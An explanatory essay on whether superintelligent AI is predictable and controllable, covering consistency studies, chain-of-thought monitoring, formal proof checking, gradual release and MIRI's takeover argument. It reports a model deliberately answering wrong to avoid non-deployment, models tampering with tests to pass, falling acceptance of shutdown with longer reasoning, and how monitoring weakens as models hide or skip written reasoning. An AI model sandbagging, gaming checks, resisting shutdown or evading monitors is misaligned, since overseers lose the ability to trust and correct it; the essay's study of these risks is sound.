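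Reasoning can make a model's answers more consistent even without special safety training. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave models dilemmas in which honesty costs money, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. The models favoured honesty about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer at once. They favoured it more after reasoning, and generally more the longer they reasoned. When the researchers generated five chains of thought for each dilemma, honest recommendations rarely changed from one to the next, but dishonest ones often did. Longer reasoning therefore moved the models towards the answer they gave more consistently. The study tested only the models' advice, not what they would do themselves.

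### Tests on newer models

The models in the Hot Mess study date from 2025, and tests on newer ones give mixed results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks included open-ended research questions and simulated airline customer service. The researchers scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

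Reasoning models were more reliable overall, but they weren't significantly more consistent at customer service. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. The comparison is a bit unfair to the reasoning models because Rabanser and colleagues set the other models to pick the most likely text at every step, a setting that wasn't available for the reasoning models.

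Other studies had mixed results. On the common-sense questions of *BrainBench* (2026), the most consistent model was Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning (74.0 per cent consistency and 80.3 per cent accuracy). Reasoning raised its overall accuracy by 3 points but lowered its scores in several categories of question. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tested small models on questions about cities and found that reasoning made no clear difference to their consistency. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), two runs of the same task agreed less often with reasoning (65 to 94 per cent of cases) than without it (90 to 99 per cent).

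These results don't necessarily conflict with the budget experiment, which compared less reasoning with more. Turning reasoning on might add variation that longer reasoning partly removes.

### Which kind of unpredictability the results concern

The Hot Mess study is mainly about variation between runs, as are the tests of consistency in newer models and the repeated safety answers that Pathmanathan and Huang collected. Sutskever's chess example is about a different kind of unpredictability, the surprise caused by a program's superior skill.

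There is less evidence on *unpredictability in steps*. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but took them in different orders. An observer could therefore predict roughly what an agent would do, but not in what order. None of these studies tested whether experts could predict a model's next step, which would be the closest parallel to the chess example.

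The fruit-counting and honesty experiments concern *unpredictability in results*, meaning how hard it is to predict whether an answer will be right or honest. Longer reasoning made the results harder to predict for Opus 4's counting, but easier to predict for the recommendations in the honesty dilemmas.

Several results bear on *unpredictability in new situations*, including the odd mistakes that standard arithmetic tests had missed and the gap between OpenAI's test situations and its realistic chats. Reasoning for an unfamiliar length of time can also be a new situation for a model. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the models reasoned for longer, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3. A safety test with short reasoning may therefore not show how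 a model behaves with long reasoning. Models also behave unexpectedly outside such experiments. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

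## What follows for controlling and aligning superintelligent systems

People can control something without predicting everything it does, so superintelligence might still be controllable even if Sutskever is right about unpredictability. But they would need a substitute for prediction, and each obvious substitute has a weakness that gets worse as systems become more capable.

### From surprise to loss of control

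Sutskever left his audience to imagine the "issues" that unpredictable systems would bring. The usual worry is that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't predict what it will do. This assumes that control requires prediction. Vinge's Principle supports the claim that people can't predict a superintelligence, at least for some of its actions.

The second premise is false as it stands. A hospital director can oversee a surgeon without predicting each cut he will make. She knows what he is trying to achieve, can ask him to talk through the operation as he works, sees how his patients recover, and can start him on minor procedures. The argument holds only if nothing like this would work on a superintelligence, and if some of its surprises would be harmful and hard to undo. A chess program's surprises are harmless because it can only move pieces.

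Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* uses the reasoning behind Vinge's Principle to prove that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be 100 per cent safe. He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way.

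Neither result supports that conclusion. To know that a system is safe, people only need to know that it will never do certain things, not predict exactly what it will do. For example, people know that a standard die won't land on seven even though they can't predict the roll. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to make such proofs possible. Yampolskiy himself accepts that people can make some predictions about the systems they design, and that this makes safer AI possible. Also, no aircraft or medicine meets a standard of one hundred per cent safety.

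The die comparison is limited because people know all six faces of a die. Yampolskiy quotes a description of systems that could win using options people hadn't imagined and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them. The description likens containing such systems to people of the 10th century trying to contain those of the 20th. A list of forbidden actions would be little use against such a system because it would omit the actions people couldn't imagine.

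His paper also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that superintelligence would make the future unpredictable. Bostrom reasoned that the creators of a superintelligence may be able to influence its values, and that a very powerful system will reshape the world to fit those values. Anyone who knew them could then predict roughly how the world would end up, without knowing any of the steps.

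### Predicting through goals

Bostrom's argument applies Vingean uncertainty to the whole world, claiming that we can predict the result without knowing the steps that lead to it. We can make this kind of prediction about Deep Blue because its programmers knew its goal. But nobody writes down the goals of a modern neural network, and its developers can't tell from its trained connections what it will pursue.

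The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured one simple thing, passing on genes, but humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Even someone who fully understood what natural selection favoured would have struggled to predict that humans would prefer their ice cream frozen.

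MIRI nevertheless thinks the result is predictable. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control. Humans depend on many of the same resources, and they might switch the system off or build a rival. On this view, a superintelligence with almost any unintended goal would wipe people out, even though nobody can say how. MIRI adds that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as not knowing the winning numbers doesn't give a lottery ticket a 50 per cent chance. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively.

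The lottery comparison is weaker than it looks, because a lottery draws at random while developers select for good behaviour throughout training. Even if most possible goals would be disastrous, that doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce one. MIRI's main argument is the one about evolution, that training produces rough stand-ins for the intended goal, which stop working when the system becomes much more capable. This may be right, but it depends on how training carries over to new situations, which counting possible goals can't settle.

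MIRI also uses the chess program Stockfish to show what relentless pursuit of a goal looks like. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an online reply, objects that many different goals look like "trying to win" on a chessboard, but only a few of them would look like that in the real world. Training on chess doesn't favor those few over the others. A commenter answered that a superintelligence wouldn't be trained on something as narrow as chess. That's fair, but it also means that Stockfish gives MIRI's argument little support.

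Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, raises a narrower version of the worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do its assigned task, from value alignment, whether it sticks to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. Bostrom's prediction depends on value alignment. As systems become smarter, they encounter situations less and less like those in their training, and the values they learned may not carry over.

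Pachocki describes two ways of training for alignment. One rewards a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned. The other builds on examples of good behaviour in the pre-training text, but later training on very hard tasks can teach a model to bend good-sounding reasoning towards whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki says the field has no satisfactory theory of how training generalises and probably won't have one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

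This differs from chess, where people know the program's goal but its skill makes its moves hard to guess. Here people are unsure of the goal, so they can't use it to predict the result.

### Reading the reasoning

People who can't be sure of a system's values might still catch it planning something bad. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a system's behaviour from what the observer can see. The observer was another AI model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, which read the tested model's chain of thought, its actions, or both.

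The study used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In one type of test, the researchers set a coding task that was impossible to complete honestly, and the monitor had to detect that the model had cheated if its code passed the checks. In another, the model had to solve a mathematics problem that had only a few possible methods, and the monitor looked for evidence of one of them. In a third, the researchers changed something in the prompt, and the monitor had to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. For example, a model was told that it wouldn't be deployed if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and one chain of thought included "So choose C to be wrong" after this warning.

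Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, give the scoring formula:

score = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 95 per cent of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another.

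Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. A smaller model that reasoned more could roughly match a larger one that reasoned less, and was easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power. But the monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI also warns that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour outside the tests.

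The more a model reasons, the easier it is for an observer who can read the reasoning to tell what the model is doing, which is close to the opposite of Sutskever's claim. This is consistent with the finding that unusually long reasoning goes with more varied answers, because two runs can each be easy to follow and still end differently.

However, a monitor can notice an action as it forms without having forecast it. Vinge's Principle doesn't rule this out, because the monitor reads reasoning the model has already written and doesn't have to find the plan itself. Similarly, a grandmaster who reads a chess program's analysis can see a brilliant move coming without being able to find it. For safety, though, the monitor has to recognise that a plan is dangerous, and someone has to be able to stop the action in time. Recognising a dangerous plan gets harder as the gap in ability between the monitor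 and the model grows. Somewhat encouragingly, Guan and colleagues found that weaker monitors got better at watching a stronger model when the monitors reasoned more, and improved faster when they could read the model's chain of thought.

Less than nine months later, Pachocki, who co-wrote the study, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The method depends on developers not rewarding or punishing the chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. He gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, they can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

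The last reason describes a case like that of the chess program that plays at grandmaster level without search. Such a system can surprise people without producing any reasoning they can read. The study's result may still hold within a single model, which could be easier to monitor when it reasons for longer, even if each new generation is harder to monitor than the last. Pachocki hopes that researchers can regain some of the lost ability to monitor models by also monitoring activity inside the network, but he expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how confident people can be in monitoring.

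### Checking the result

If people can check what a system produces, they may not need to follow how it got there. The clearest examples come from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the unique games conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that it can be extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once.

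Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, published his wife Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to the AI's proof. She is a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. The AI's proof relies on a code, a way of representing information, but uses none of the standard candidates, which Moshkovitz knew. She called the construction "completely new" and "bizarre", and still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to gather its main claims from different parts of the text. So an expert on this problem didn't foresee the method and couldn't easily follow it afterwards.

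We still know the proof is correct because it came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The author writes out every step in a formal language, and Lean tests whether each one follows logically. Nobody has to understand the idea behind the proof or trust whoever wrote it. In *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Hartnett describes how mathematicians can also split a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is right. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but that is usually far easier than reading the proof.

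Lean can reject a false proof before it does any damage, but most actions have no such check. Suppose a superintelligence designs a drug to slow ageing. Nobody can write "works and does no serious harm" as a formal statement about human bodies, and the evidence would arrive only after people had taken the drug for years. A bad drug, or an order to move troops, can do its damage before anyone knows the result.

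Weaker checks are also easier to cheat. In OpenAI's impossible coding tasks, some models passed by tampering with the tests. Human approval is a weak check too. MIRI argues that training on human ratings fails when the raters can't fully understand a proposed plan or its long-term consequences.

Formal checking can extend somewhat beyond mathematics. Lean, for example, began as a Microsoft project for proving software correct. People could also restrict a superintelligence to work they can check, but that would exclude most of what they want one for.

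### Releasing gradually

The remaining option is to release systems in stages and correct problems as they appear. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, began with nearly the opposite plan. It had one goal, one product and one roadmap, and would stay out of the race to release new models, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

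In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether his company still planned to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever answered "maybe" and said he still liked the idea of avoiding the market's "rat race", but now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He added that even the direct route would have involved a gradual release, so the question was what to release first.

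His main reason was that people, including most AI researchers, can't imagine what future systems will be like. Reading an essay about powerful AI doesn't have the same effect as seeing it at work. He expected that once AI started to feel powerful, companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety and governments would want to act. This fits his Vancouver claim, since showing people a system makes sense if they can't predict what it will do.

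The argument that gradual release makes the systems themselves safer came mostly from Patel. He pointed out that flying became safer, and bugs in the Linux operating system became harder to find, because people used planes and Linux, noticed failures and fixed them. He couldn't see why superintelligence would be different.

Engineers can learn from a plane crash because they are still alive to investigate it, but MIRI argues that a superintelligence that seized control might not leave anyone able to try again. People would therefore have to get alignment right on the first critical try. Weaker systems may not provide the necessary practice. Testing a system that has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do with one, and a system with bad goals could behave well until it had the chance. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in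 a board game while they know you're watching.

Even without deception, a small release can miss a rare disaster. A system that fails disastrously in three of every 10,000 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 10,000 trial tasks without a disaster. If the company then let it do a million tasks a day, the system would cause about 300 disasters a day. Gradual release is much better at finding frequent, minor faults, like most of those in Patel's examples.

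Sutskever described superintelligence to Patel as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. A system like that keeps changing after its release, so the public would be using a system that differs from the one its developers tested.

Besides supporting gradual release, Sutskever told Patel that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how. He seems to have said nothing more in public about gradual release since then. OpenAI, his former company, has taken up an idea similar to the cap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Smaller steps would make it more likely that tests of one system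 are useful for judging the next. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be, because working that out would take a theory of generalisation, which Pachocki says the field doesn't have.
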